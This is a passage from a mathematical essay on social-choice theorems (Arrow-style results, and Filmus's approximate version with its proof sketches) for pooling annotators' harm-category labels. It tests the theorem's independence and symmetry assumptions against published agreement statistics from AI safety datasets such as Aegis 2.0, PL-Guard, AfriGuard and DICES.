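A project like Aegis 2.0 cannot have a dictator, so it does not face the theorem's choice between a dictator and the risk of an empty category. Unless it fixes some of the labels, voting alone cannot rule out an empty category.

There is an exception if each annotator's own share is large and varied enough to contain every category. Suppose annotator 1 labels items 1 to 3 and annotator 2 labels items 4 to 6, and each item simply takes the label it receives:

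| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | V | S | F | | | |
| Annotator 2 | | | | F | V | S |
| Pooled | V | S | F | F | V | S |

If both annotators must use all three categories within their own shares, the pooled list always contains all three, and neither annotator decides everything. This doesn't contradict the proof, which assumed only that annotators would use every category over the whole batch. The pooled list would contain all three even if only one annotator had to use them all within a share. Most of *PL-Guard* is divided this way, with one reviewer for each item, so if any one reviewer used all 14 hazards and the safe label, no category would be empty. But nobody can guarantee in advance that a share will contain a genuine case of every hazard.

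### Collecting items until every category is full

In the theorem, the number of items is fixed before anyone labels them. Teams that build safety datasets can often look at the labels and then add more items. This makes it easy to deal with the empty fraud category in the first four-item example, where majority voting returned V, V, S, V. The team looks for another item that might be fraud, and the annotators vote on it in the usual way:

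| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | F | V | S | V | F |
| Annotator 2 | V | F | S | V | F |
| Annotator 3 | V | V | F | S | F |
| Majority | V | V | S | V | F |

Every category now has an item, the rule still works item by item, and nobody is a dictator. If the vote on item 5 had gone against fraud, the team could have kept trying new items until a vote put one under fraud.

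The team labels items until every category has at least one, or a larger number such as 50 or 1,000, so it does not need a voting method that fills every category in a given batch. Surjectivity, the condition that every category is filled, becomes a rule for when to stop labelling, and the theorem does not restrict this procedure. With five items, as with four, majority voting leaves a category empty for some combinations of annotators' lists. When that happens, the team labels more items.

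Any dataset the team finishes will be complete, but nobody can guarantee when that will happen. If the annotators never agree on a case of fraud, the team will keep collecting forever. For most teams, this problem is much easier than the one in the theorem, because they can see which category is short of items and look for suitable ones.

*PL-Guard* used a language model to write harmful questions for each hazard on Llama Guard's list. After the annotators had labelled everything, it selected 50 items for each hazard and 200 safe items for the test set. No category in the test set could be empty, because it selected the items by label.

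In the same project, some categories were empty in part of the data for a reason unrelated to voting. To get more training data, the team translated about 8,000 examples from another dataset, WildGuard. Four of the team's hazard categories, including non-violent crime and child sexual exploitation, had no counterpart in WildGuard, so the translated data contained no examples of them. The team still had its own examples of these hazards, and later added more than 100,000 items from PolyGuard, a dataset with the same categories as Llama Guard.

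*SafeAtlas-VL* could not rely on web collection alone, because many harmful scenes appear too rarely there. The team therefore wrote or adapted 1.1 million image descriptions, some of them for particular harm categories, and used seven image generators to produce 26.8 million pictures. People checked 100 images from each of the 15 categories, along with one request and one response per image, and judged 94.3% of these 4,500 items correct. Targeted collection can add examples to a category and still leave it small, as with defamation, which has only 259 of the labelled images in the training set.

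*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent NVIDIA dataset that also includes synthetic examples, along with existing datasets and images labelled by in-house annotators. The list of harms comes from Aegis 2.0, with economic harm added. Singh and colleagues generate synthetic examples mainly for refusals and attempts to get round a model's safeguards, but also for harms that are scarce, subject to legal restrictions or unsafe for annotators to write about.

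Writing an item for a category is different from fixing its label. Under a fixed-label rule, an item counts as fraud even if every annotator disagrees. If a team writes an item as an example of fraud and then puts it to a vote, the annotators can still label it as something else, and the team has to write another example.

The requests and responses in *SafeAtlas-VL* fall in between. Each item's category comes from the description that the image matched. The three guard models cannot move an item from defamation to fraud, and can remove it from defamation only by all labelling it safe. This is almost a fixed-label rule, and it would leave defamation empty only if all three models labelled all 4,755 items in that category safe. As the theorem predicts for fixed labels, the guard models do not affect which kind of harm an item is assigned to, although a separate model checked each request and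 response against the intended category before it entered the dataset.

Teams can change the categories as well as the items, whereas the theorem takes both as given. GuardZoo merged categories that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, reducing 19 categories to 15. Aegis 2.0 added nine finer categories because annotators had described harms that the original list did not cover, so at least one annotator must have reported each category. These categories may still never win a vote, for the same reason that fraud could lose on three separate items in the first example, and Ghosh and colleagues do describe them as sparse.

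GuardZoo comes closest to a batch fixed in advance, because the team selected its conversations from older datasets and then relabelled all of them. But those datasets already had labels, so the team could tell roughly what kinds of conversations it was selecting.

### A guarantee for every possible set of answers

These teams needed full categories only in the dataset they actually produced, and they could check for that by counting. None of them needed a rule that would work for every set of answers their annotators might have given.

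The difference is very large for real datasets. In the four-item example, three annotators can submit 46,656 combinations of complete lists. Suppose three annotators labelled all 15,012 unsafe examples in Aegis 2.0, choosing one of 22 labels for each example (the 12 core categories, the nine finer ones and "Other"). They would make 3 × 15,012 = 45,036 choices, so there would be 22<sup>45,036</sup> possible sets of answers, a number with about 60,000 digits. The theorem shows that the plurality rule leaves a category empty for at least one of these sets.

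Even the smallest categories in these datasets would be empty only after many coincidences. Defamation would have disappeared from the images in *SafeAtlas-VL* only if the two models had agreed on that label for none of the 259 images. The exact theorem involves no probabilities, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a team is to get such a set of answers.

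## Does the result survive if a category may occasionally be empty?

A team might accept a voting rule that leaves a category empty once in a thousand batches. The theorems discussed so far do not exclude this, because they cover only rules that never leave a category empty. In May 2026, Filmus proved that tolerating such failures doesn't allow any new kind of rule, provided that the annotators' labels are random in a particular way and the failures are rare enough. How rare they must be depends mainly on the number of items. For batches of a few hundred items or more, the permitted failure rate can be so low that no team would notice the difference between it and zero.

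### The theorem

The **failure rate** of a rule is the probability that its pooled list leaves some category empty. This depends on how the labels arise, and Filmus assumes **symmetric i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) labels**. Each annotator independently draws a whole list from the same distribution μ. Under μ, every complete list has positive probability, every incomplete list has probability zero, and renaming the categories doesn't change any of the probabilities.

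In the four-item example, the 36 complete lists fall into six groups of six, one for each pair of items that can share a label. The six lists in a group must be equally likely, because renaming the categories can turn any of them into any other. The groups can differ in probability, so items 1 and 2 might share a label more often than items 3 and 4 do. Each category has probability 1/3 on any single item.

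A rule is **far from constant** if no item gets the same pooled label almost all the time. More exactly, for a chosen number ε, the probability that *f<sub>i</sub>* returns *c* is less than 1 − ε for every item *i* and category *c*. The same ε measures how close a rule is to a dictatorship. Filmus measures both properties over columns in which every annotator picks a label independently and all categories are equally likely.

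The theorem covers all *m* ≥ *n* ≥ 2 except *m* = *n* = 2. For any such *m* and *n* and any symmetric μ, there is a threshold ε<sub>0</sub> > 0, and for every positive ε below ε<sub>0</sub> there is a δ > 0, such that the following holds for every number of annotators *p*. If a per-item rule is far from constant and has a failure rate of at most δ, then there are an annotator *k* and a renaming π with

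Pr[*f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) = π(*x<sub>k</sub>*)] ≥ 1 − ε for every item *i*.

In words, a rule that rarely fails and has no nearly fixed items copies one annotator almost all the time.

The tolerated failure rate δ may depend on ε, *m*, *n* and μ, but not on the number of annotators, *p*. If it could depend on *p*, the theorem would follow at once from the list of rules that never fail. Suppose there are three annotators and all 36 lists in the four-item example are equally likely. Any particular combination of three lists then has probability 1/46,656, so a rule with a failure rate below that never fails. With ten annotators, the same reasoning works only for rates below 36<sup>−10</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>−16</sup>. It therefore leaves open whether a large enough panel could make failures arbitrarily rare without a dictator. Filmus's theorem shows that no panel could, as long as the number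 of items stays the same and the rule stays far from constant.

Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, solved the same problem for rankings. When *p* voters choose at random among the six rankings of three candidates, Arrow's theorem shows only that a rule which meets its conditions and has no dictator produces a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) with probability at least 6<sup>−*p*</sup>. Mossel found a lower bound that does not shrink as the number of voters grows.

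Such results depend on the voters being independent, or nearly so. *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (2020) considers voters who influence one another. Mossel's conclusion holds until this influence reaches a critical strength, beyond which a rule without a dictator can avoid cycles.

### Why unanimity is not enough

In Maniquet and Mongin's theorem, unanimity excludes fixed-label rules. It no longer does so once a category may occasionally be empty. In an example by Filmus, the pooled list is always V, S, F, F, except that an item gets a different label if all annotators agree on that label. This rule works item by item, respects unanimity and has no dictator.

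This rule can fail only if the annotators all agree on at least one item. With ten annotators and symmetric labels, they all agree on a given item with probability 3 × (1/3)<sup>10</sup> = 1/19,683. The failure rate over four items is therefore at most 4/19,683, or about 1 in 4,900, and it approaches zero as the panel grows. The theorem excludes this rule only because it requires rules to be far from constant.

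### The proof for more items than categories

If *m* > *n*, the proof has three steps:

1. A general theorem turns the rule that rarely fails into a rule that never fails. The new rule changes each item's pooled label with probability less than ε.
2. The new rule must be on the exact list, so it is a dictatorship or a fixed-label rule.
3. If it were a fixed-label rule, it would label some item V whatever the annotators said. The original rule would then label that item V with probability greater than 1 − ε, but it is far from constant. So the new rule is a dictatorship, and the original rule is close to it.

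*Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates* (Alekseev and Filmus, 2025) proves the general theorem, which applies to many restrictions on lists, including "use every category". The restriction must be flexible, meaning that for each item, some allowed list stays allowed whatever label that item receives. With four items and three categories, if items 1, 2 and 3 are labelled V, S and F, item 4 can take any label. With equal numbers of items and categories, the restriction isn't flexible, because each item in an allowed list is the only one in its category.

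The proof starts by finding the influential annotators. Jones's regularity lemma gives a group of at most *M* annotators such that, for most ways the group might label an item, none of the remaining annotators has more than a slight influence on the result. *M* doesn't depend on *p*. Under a dictatorship the group needs only the dictator, and under plurality voting by a very large panel it can be empty.

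The remaining annotators then draw their lists in two stages. In the first stage, most draw a full list, but a few leave one item blank, always an item whose label is not determined by the rest of the list. In the second stage, those few fill their blanks at random, with probabilities that make the finished lists follow μ. Since nobody has more than one blank, the blanks on different items belong to different annotators. The pooled labels of the items are therefore independent given the outcome of the first stage.

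Suppose that, at this point, each of four items still has a chance of at least η of being labelled V. The pooled list V, V, V, V then has a chance of at least η<sup>4</sup>. A 2010 theorem by Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz, called "It Ain't Over Till It's Over", shows that if no annotator has much influence, a label with a reasonable chance at the start almost always keeps some chance after the first stage, when most of the votes are in.

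Finally, Alekseev and Filmus correct the rule. Wherever it would return a label whose chance is below η, the corrected rule returns a likelier one. If the corrected rule could still leave a category empty, it would do so with a list in which every label had a chance of at least η. Given the influential annotators' labels, the original rule would produce this same list with probability at least η<sup>*m*</sup>. Any particular combination of lists from the influential annotators has probability at least min(μ)<sup>*M*</sup>, where min(μ) is the probability of the least likely complete list. The original rule would therefore fail too often if its tolerated rate were

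δ = min(μ)<sup>*M*</sup> η<sup>*m*</sup> / 3.

So the corrected rule never fails. In *Approximate Polymorphisms* (2021), Chase, Filmus and colleagues had already combined the regularity lemma with the "It Ain't Over" theorem for yes/no questions where the answers to some questions determine the answer to another.

Filmus notes that this half of the theorem doesn't need symmetry. If *m* > *n*, μ can be any distribution that gives every complete list a positive probability. The distance measures must then use the actual frequencies of the labels on each item instead of treating all labels as equally frequent.

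The weakness of the proof is the size of *M*. The lemma builds the influential group in rounds. For each way the current group could label an item, there may be a different influential annotator outside the group, and the lemma adds all of them. With three categories, a group of size *s* can therefore grow to *s* + 3<sup>*s*</sup> in one round. Starting from an empty group, the bounds after successive rounds are 1, 4, 85 and about 3.6 × 10<sup>40</sup>. This growth is tower-type, meaning that each round adds another level of exponents. A smaller ε may require more rounds.

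If the 36 lists are equally likely, four rounds already give a δ with more than 10<sup>40</sup> zeros after the decimal point. This worst case comes from the method of proof, and the true δ could be much larger. Alekseev and Filmus have a version of the lemma in which the group grows far more slowly, but they have not found a way to use it for this theorem.

### The proof for equal numbers of items and categories

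If *m* = *n*, a complete list uses each category exactly once, and symmetry makes all such lists equally likely. For this case, Filmus adapts a method from *Graph Products, Fourier Analysis and Spectral Techniques* (Alon, Dinur and colleagues, 2003).

A talk abstract from DIMACS's *Discrete Math/Theory of Computing Seminar* uses a traffic light to introduce the underlying problem. Several switches, each with three positions, determine whether the light is red, yellow or green. If the light changes colour whenever every switch changes position, a single switch must control it. The abstract also includes the question of what follows if the light changes in only 99.99% of cases. The spectral method can answer questions of this kind.

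Annotators play the role of the switches in the traffic light problem. No annotator gives items 1 and 2 the same label, which corresponds to every switch changing position, so the two pooled labels must differ as well. The labelling problem is slightly harder because each item can have its own function for pooling the annotators' labels.

Consider first a rule that never fails, and let *q<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that it labels item *i* as V. Exactly one item gets V each time, so the *q<sub>i</sub>* add up to 1. The spectral argument shows in addition that, for any two items *i* and *j*,

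*n*(*n* − 2) *q<sub>i</sub>* *q<sub>j</sub>* ≤ 1 − *q<sub>i</sub>* − *q<sub>j</sub>*.

With three categories, this means that two items cannot each be V half the time, since the left side would be 3/4 and the right side 0. If each is V a third of the time, both sides are 1/3. Adding up the inequality over all *j* other than *i* gives

*n*(*n* − 2) *q<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *q<sub>i</sub>*) ≤ (*n* − 2)(1 − *q<sub>i</sub>*),

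so *q<sub>i</sub>* is either 1 or at most 1/*n*. Since the *q<sub>i</sub>* add up to 1, either one item is always V, or every item is V with probability exactly 1/*n*.

Filmus obtains the inequality by splitting the yes/no function "is this item's pooled label V?" into parts. The first part is a constant, the second adds up the separate effects of single annotators, and the rest contain the effects of combinations of two, three or more. The probability that items *i* and *j* are both V, which has to be zero, is a sum over these parts with weights 1, −1/(*n* − 1), 1/(*n* − 1)<sup>2</sup> and so on. The constant part contributes *q<sub>i</sub>q<sub>j</sub>*, so negative terms must cancel it. The effects of single annotators have the largest negative weight, but their total size is limited, which gives the inequality.

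When every *q<sub>i</sub>* is 1/*n*, the two sides are equal, and the cancellation works only if combinations of annotators have no effect. A yes/no function made up of separate individual effects can depend on only one annotator, so an item gets V exactly when one particular annotator gives it one particular label. The same is true of S and F. The annotator must be the same for all of them, or some item would get two labels, so the rule is a dictatorship. In the other case, every category has an item that always gets it, which makes the rule a fixed-label rule.

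If the rule may fail with probability δ, each of these statements holds approximately. The inequality acquires an error of order √δ, and solving it for *q<sub>i</sub>* can turn this into an error of order δ<sup>1/4</sup>. To guarantee a distance of at most ε from a dictatorship, δ therefore has to be of order ε<sup>4</sup>, so halving ε makes the tolerated rate 16 times smaller. Filmus does not calculate the constant, which depends on *n*. (At one point the 2026 paper has two items receive the same category in response to *different* labels from the dictator. They must respond to the same label, as in the exact case, and the conclusion still follows.)

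### How far a better proof could raise the tolerated rate

Filmus conjectures that the tower-type dependence can be improved to a polynomial or even a linear one. The history of Arrow's theorem gives some reason for optimism. In 2002, Gil Kalai proved a linear dependence for rules that treat three candidates alike. Mossel's theorem covered far more rules, but with an exponential dependence, δ = exp(−*C*/ε<sup>21</sup>) for a constant *C*, which Filmus describes as linear. Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, raised this to order ε<sup>3</sup> and showed that this is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. An earlier example by Keller had already ruled out a linear dependence in general.

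A linear dependence is also impossible for classifications with at least twice as many items as categories. The following argument is original. Take six items whose usual pooled labels are V, S, F, V, S, F. The pooled labels of items 1 to 3 depend on annotators 1 to 5, and those of items 4 to 6 depend on annotators 6 to 10. An item usually pooled as V becomes S if all five of its annotators label it S. Similarly, S becomes F if all five choose F, and F becomes V if all five choose V.

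Each item changes with probability (1/3)<sup>5</sup> = 1/243. Violence can be empty only if items 1 and 4 both change, which has probability (1/243)<sup>2</sup> because they depend on different annotators. The same is true of the other two categories, so the failure rate is at most 3 × (1/243)<sup>2</sup> = 1/19,683. But the rule is not close to a dictatorship, and it counts as far from constant for any ε below 1/243. Larger groups of annotators give the same result for smaller ε, so δ can be at most about 3ε<sup>2</sup>.

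With more items, each category can have more of these nearly fixed items. If *t* is *m*/*n* rounded down, then δ is at most about *n*ε<sup>*t*</sup>. The dependence could still be polynomial, but its exponent has to grow with the number of items per category.

### Majority voting on three or four items

The failure rate of majority voting can be calculated exactly for very small batches. The calculations here are original. Suppose three annotators each label the same three items, using each of V, S and F once, with all six orders equally likely. Each item gets the majority label, or annotator 1's label if all three disagree.

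By symmetry, we can take annotator 1's list to be V, S, F. The other two annotators then have 6 × 6 = 36 equally likely pairs of lists. They can change a pooled label only where they agree with each other and disagree with annotator 1.

- In 6 pairs, annotators 2 and 3 have identical lists. Their list wins, and it is complete.
- In 12 pairs, they agree on no item. Annotator 1's list wins, and it is complete.
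- In 18 pairs, they agree on exactly one item. There are nine choices of item and agreed label, each with two pairs. In three of these choices, the agreed label is also annotator 1's, so nothing changes. In the other six, one item moves to a category that another item already occupies, and its old category is left empty.

So 6 × 2 = 12 of the 36 pairs fail, which is a failure rate of one third. Here is one of them:

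| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | V | S | F |
| Annotator 2 | S | V | F |
| Annotator 3 | S | F | V |
| Pooled | S | S | F |

With four items, one category has a spare item, which helps a little. We can take annotator 1's list to be V, V, S, F and let the other two annotators each give any of the 36 complete lists, which makes 1,296 pairs. The table sorts these pairs by where annotators 2 and 3 agree. A "choice" specifies which items they agree on and the labels they give those items.

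| Annotators 2 and 3 agree on | Choices | Pairs per choice | Choices that leave a category empty | Failing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no item | 1 | 288 | 0 | 0 |
| one item | 12 | 42 | 4 | 168 |
| two items, with the same label | 18 | 2 | 13 | 26 |
| two items, with different labels | 36 | 8 | 14 | 112 |
| three items | 24 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| all four items | 36 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The third column counts the pairs of complete lists that have the agreed labels and differ everywhere else. If the two annotators agree only that item 1 is V, for instance, each must still use S and F on items 2 to 4. Each annotator then has 12 possible lists, and 42 of the 144 pairs differ on all three items. The four failing choices in the second row are those that move item 3 or item 4 to another category. These are the only items annotator 1 placed in S and F.

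In total, 306 of the 1,296 pairs fail (17/72, or about 24%). Majority voting therefore leaves a category empty on 11,016 of the 46,656 combinations of lists that three annotators can submit.

### Majority voting on hundreds of items

The failure rate falls quickly as the batch grows. Suppose a large panel uses the plurality rule, with ties going to the first annotator who chose one of the tied labels. Each annotator labels every item independently, with all *n* categories equally likely, and starts over if any category is left empty.

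The rule treats all categories alike, so each category wins a given item with probability 1/*n*. The results for different items are almost independent, since annotators seldom have to start again when the batch is large. Violence therefore wins no item at all with probability of about (1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*m*</sup>. Adding this up over all categories gives a failure rate of roughly

*n*(1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

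With 14 categories, the number of hazards in *PL-Guard*, this original estimate gives the following figures:

| Items | Approximate failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.85% |
| 200 | 5 in a million |
| 1,000 | 9 × 10<sup>−32</sup> |

This voting rule is far from constant, because every category wins each item equally often. It is also far from any dictatorship, because in a large panel the winning label on an item gets only slightly more than 1/14 of the votes. An average annotator therefore agrees with the pooled label about 7% of the time.

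δ must be lower than the failure rates in the table, because otherwise plurality voting would be a counterexample to the theorem. For 1,000 items, the theorem can show that a rule is close to a dictatorship only if the rule fails less than about once in 10<sup>31</sup> batches. A team that would accept one failure in a million batches can therefore use plurality voting without conflicting with the theorem.

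A better proof could not change this, because the limit comes from an actual rule that fails this rarely. The limit is even lower for the nearly fixed items in the previous example. With 1,000 items and 14 categories, *t* is 71, so for ε = 0.1 the tolerated rate is at most about 14 × 0.1<sup>71</sup>, or 1.4 × 10<sup>−70</sup>.

These figures assume that an annotator's labels for different items are unrelated. Other symmetric distributions can give much higher failure rates. For example, if nearly every annotator gave items 15 to 1,000 the same label as item 1, the batch would behave almost like one with only 14 items. A large batch therefore makes failures rare only if its items give each category many separate chances to win.

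### How close is close to a dictatorship?

Even where the theorem applies, its conclusion can be weaker than it sounds. Suppose three annotators label an item with one of 14 categories, and the majority label wins. If all three disagree, the item gets the label of a lead annotator. With uniform random labels, there are three possibilities (the calculation is again original):

| Labels | Probability | Pooled label |
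|---|---|---|
| All three differ | 156/196 | the lead's |
| At least one other annotator agrees with the lead | 27/196 | the lead's |
| The other two agree with each other against the lead | 13/196 | the other two's |

The first probability is (13/14) × (12/14), the second is 1 − (13/14)<sup>2</sup>, and the third is (13/14) × (1/14). The pooled label differs from the lead's in 13 of 196 cases, or 6.6%. For ε = 0.07, this ordinary majority vote would count as close to a dictatorship.

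This is because random labels from 14 categories seldom match, so the other two annotators rarely outvote the lead. With three categories, the same rule departs from the lead in 2/9 (22%) of cases. But with any number of categories, the other two annotators win whenever they agree, so they can correct the lead's mistakes, which they could not do under a real dictatorship.

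## Do real annotators produce symmetric i.i.d. labels?

Filmus's theorem about rare failures assumes that annotators draw their lists independently from one distribution that treats all categories alike. From this assumption we can predict how often two annotators agree on an item, a rate that many labelling teams measure and publish.

The prediction takes a few lines to derive (the derivation is original). By symmetry, every category has the same probability on any given item, which is 1/*n*. Since the annotators draw independently, both choose violence with probability 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>, and the same is true of every other category. Adding up over all *n* categories, they agree with probability

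*n* × 1/*n*<sup>2</sup> = 1/*n*.

Three annotators all agree on an item with probability 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>. This applies to each item separately, so it doesn't matter how an annotator's labels for different items are related. With 14 categories, two annotators should agree on about 7% of items, and three on about 0.5%.

Many teams report kappa, which is agreement corrected for chance:

κ = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>).

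Here *P*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if annotators used each label as often as they did but ignored the items. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators and Fleiss's kappa is for more. With symmetric i.i.d. labels, *P*<sub>o</sub> and *P*<sub>e</sub> both average 1/*n*, so kappa should be about zero.

It would be strange for annotators to label symmetrically. Suppose one annotator labels a batch perfectly, while another draws the same distinctions but always swaps the labels "fraud" and "violence". Under a symmetric distribution, their two lists of labels are equally likely. A team would probably dismiss the second annotator. For *A multilingual dataset for offensive language and hate speech detection* (2024), which contains tweets in Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, the team accepted agreement of 60% or more.

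### How often annotators agree

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of safe and unsafe prompts in English and ten African languages. For each language, three native speakers chose the most apparent of ten harm categories for each prompt. On average, all three chose the same category for 97.0% of prompts, with a range from 89.8% for Oromo to 100% for Wolof, and the mean Fleiss's kappa was 0.977. If the labels had been symmetric and i.i.d., all three would have agreed on 1% of prompts.

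Some of this agreement comes from how the team built the dataset. A language model wrote each scenario with a particular category in mind, which probably made the prompts easier to classify. Where agreement was low, the team told the annotators so and asked them to review their labels, without saying which items were in dispute. But these two steps can hardly explain the whole difference between 1% and 97%.

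Datasets with messier items also show far more agreement than the assumption predicts. The three models that labelled GuardZoo gave exactly the same answer for 62% of its 32,460 conversations. If each had drawn one of 16 labels at random (15 harm categories and "safe"), all three would have matched on about 0.4%, or 127 conversations. The models could also name several categories at once, which makes a chance match even less likely.

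*ATBench* (2026) is a benchmark of action records from AI agents. Three graduate students classified 50 unsafe records. On average, their labels matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time for the type of real-world harm and 67.3% of the time for how the agent failed, where the categories are closer in meaning. With *n* categories, an annotator with symmetric labels would match any given label with probability 1/*n*, which is at most one half.

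Ghosh and colleagues report annotator agreement of about 74% for Aegis 2.0. Chance agreement would be about 4% across the dataset's 24 labels, and 50% if only "safe" and "unsafe" counted.

Other teams measured agreement on these two labels. For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a language model judged 1,050 prompt-response pairs, and all three agreed on 948. In *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic benchmark, two annotators agreed on the safety of 1,236 of 1,440 responses. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), four automated methods of scoring safety had a joint kappa of 0.56.

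| Source | Annotators | Labels | Measured agreement | Expected with symmetric i.i.d. labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azime and colleagues | 3 people per language | 10 categories | all three: 97.0% | 1% | 0.977 |
| *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* | 3 models | safe, or any of 15 categories | all three: 62.0% | under 0.4% | not given |
| *ATBench* | 3 people | types of harm | with final label: 84.7% | at most 50% | not given |
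| *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* | 2 people, 1 model | safe, unsafe | all three: 90.3% | 25% | 0.72 |
| *SalamahBench* | 2 people | safe, unsafe | both: 85.8% | 50% | 0.714 |

Agreement is sometimes much lower. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) looked for published agreement figures for 25 single-language safety datasets and found them for only six. The lowest was a kappa of 0.13 for extreme speech in Swahili, and the highest was 0.75 for hate speech in Hausa. The paper suggests that when trained local annotators cannot agree whether a passage is derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous, they probably do not share the distinction behind these categories. Labels come closest to the theorem's assumption in such cases, because if a category name means something different to each annotator, the name each one chooses may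 be close to random.

However, a low kappa does not show that labels are symmetric. For *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean benchmark, raters checked whether 110 items had been put in the right category. They agreed 92.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.17 because they nearly always answered yes. If two raters each say yes to 96% of items without looking at them, they agree on 0.96<sup>2</sup> + 0.04<sup>2</sup> = 92.3% of items. Their answers are independent and kappa is zero, but if their answers were also symmetric, they would agree only half the time. Raw agreement is therefore a better test of the assumption than kappa.

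Annotators' disagreements are not symmetric either. In *Paved with True Intents*, two or more annotators rated each of 225 prompts on a four-point scale from safe to harmful. When two annotators disagreed, they were usually one step apart. With symmetric i.i.d. labels, every pair of different ratings would be equally common, so half of all disagreements would be two or three steps apart.

### Fixed items and random items

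Which part of the assumption fails depends on whether the items count as random.

Suppose first that the batch is fixed and contains a request for instructions on building a gun. The team picks annotators at random from a large pool and has them work separately. Their lists may well be i.i.d., because each annotator is equally likely to be any member of the pool. But almost everyone in the pool would label the gun request "weapons", so the distribution isn't symmetric. Part of the theorem still holds, because Filmus doesn't need symmetry when there are more items than categories.

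Now suppose the team also picks the item at random from a collection with equally many items in each category. Before anyone has seen the item, no category is more likely than another, so the labels can be symmetric on average. The test set of *PL-Guard* nearly has this form, but GuardZoo does not, because its categories differ greatly in size. However, the annotators are no longer independent. If annotator 1 chooses "weapons", the item is probably about weapons, and annotator 2 will probably choose the same label.

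A simple model, which is original, shows how strong this dependence is. Each annotator gives an item its correct category with probability *a*, and otherwise picks one of the other *n* − 1 categories at random. Two annotators can agree by both being right or by making the same mistake, so they agree with probability

*a*<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *a*)<sup>2</sup>/(*n* − 1).

Chance agreement is 1/*n*, since all categories are equally common. Putting both into the formula for kappa gives

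κ = ((*na* − 1)/(*n* − 1))<sup>2</sup>.

For 14 categories, the results are:

| Probability of a correct label | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1/14 | 7% | 0 |
| 50% | 27% | 0.21 |
| 80% | 64% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.80 |

Kappa is zero only if *a* = 1/*n*, when the annotators are guessing. In this model, any annotator who does better than guessing violates the theorem's assumption.

### Annotators with different standards

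The assumption also requires all annotators' labels to have the same distribution. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) tested whether people from different backgrounds see the same harms. They recruited 23 to 25 people from each of 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. In the resulting DIVE dataset, 637 raters scored the harmfulness of 1,000 pairs of prompts and generated images on a five-point scale, and each pair had at least 20 raters. Overall reliability was only 0.24, partly because the team had deliberately chosen pairs on which earlier raters disagreed.

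The groups differed in a consistent direction. When asked how harmful they personally found an image, women gave a higher score than men with probability 0.55, and Black raters gave a higher score than White raters with probability 0.57. The youngest and oldest groups barely differed, with a probability of 0.503. All these gaps shrank when raters were asked how harmful other people would find the image.

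Even small differences can change pooled labels. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and averaged each set by the same rule to decide whether an image was safe. Of the 450 pairs in the dataset that concern bias, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters were each likely to flag 24 to 28 as unsafe when a panel of the remaining raters called them safe.

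Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to recover the unstated rules that annotators follow. Their method marks which concepts, such as a drug or a refusal by the model, occur in a text. It then fits a simple model that predicts one annotator's labels from these concepts. To test it, they instructed one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted models showed the difference.

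They then applied the method to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations. Annotators were told to judge only the AI model's response, but some marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user had written. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing. Groups also differed. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat, and the model replied kindly and began talking about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to find this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it.

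These differences don't always violate the assumption. If a team picks annotators at random from a mixed pool, each has the same chance of being strict or lenient, so their lists still come from one distribution. But a team that recruits one person from each group, or uses the same three people throughout, has annotators with different distributions.

Panels of language models are usually of this second kind, because a team chooses particular models. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six models classified 300 queries about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance as safe, unsafe or "dual-use". Llama-3.3-70B called 81% of them safe, Gemma-3-27B only 13%, and the other four between 45% and 75%. On 56 queries about violence and similar harms, every model called fewer than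 10% safe. The models therefore have similar standards for obvious harms and very different ones for risky advice. Oesterling and colleagues also compared five models on responses about drugs and weapons, and every pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the responses.

### Annotators who share their errors

Annotators on the same project receive the same training, but this need not make their labels dependent. Before labelling *ReasoningShield* (2025), a dataset about the reasoning of AI models, three experts labelled 50 practice samples and discussed their differences, which raised their kappa from 0.71 to 0.80. The experts for *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) also went through 50 samples together until they reached consensus. Such discussions change the distribution from which all the annotators draw, but they can still draw their labels independently afterwards.

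Feedback on the items themselves can make annotators' labels depend on each other. The project leads for Aegis 2.0 rechecked at least 15% of the items and sent corrections to the annotators, so several annotators might change a label because of the same correction. The two annotators of *SalamahBench* saw a proposed category for each prompt and could accept or reject it. A wrong but plausible proposal could mislead both.

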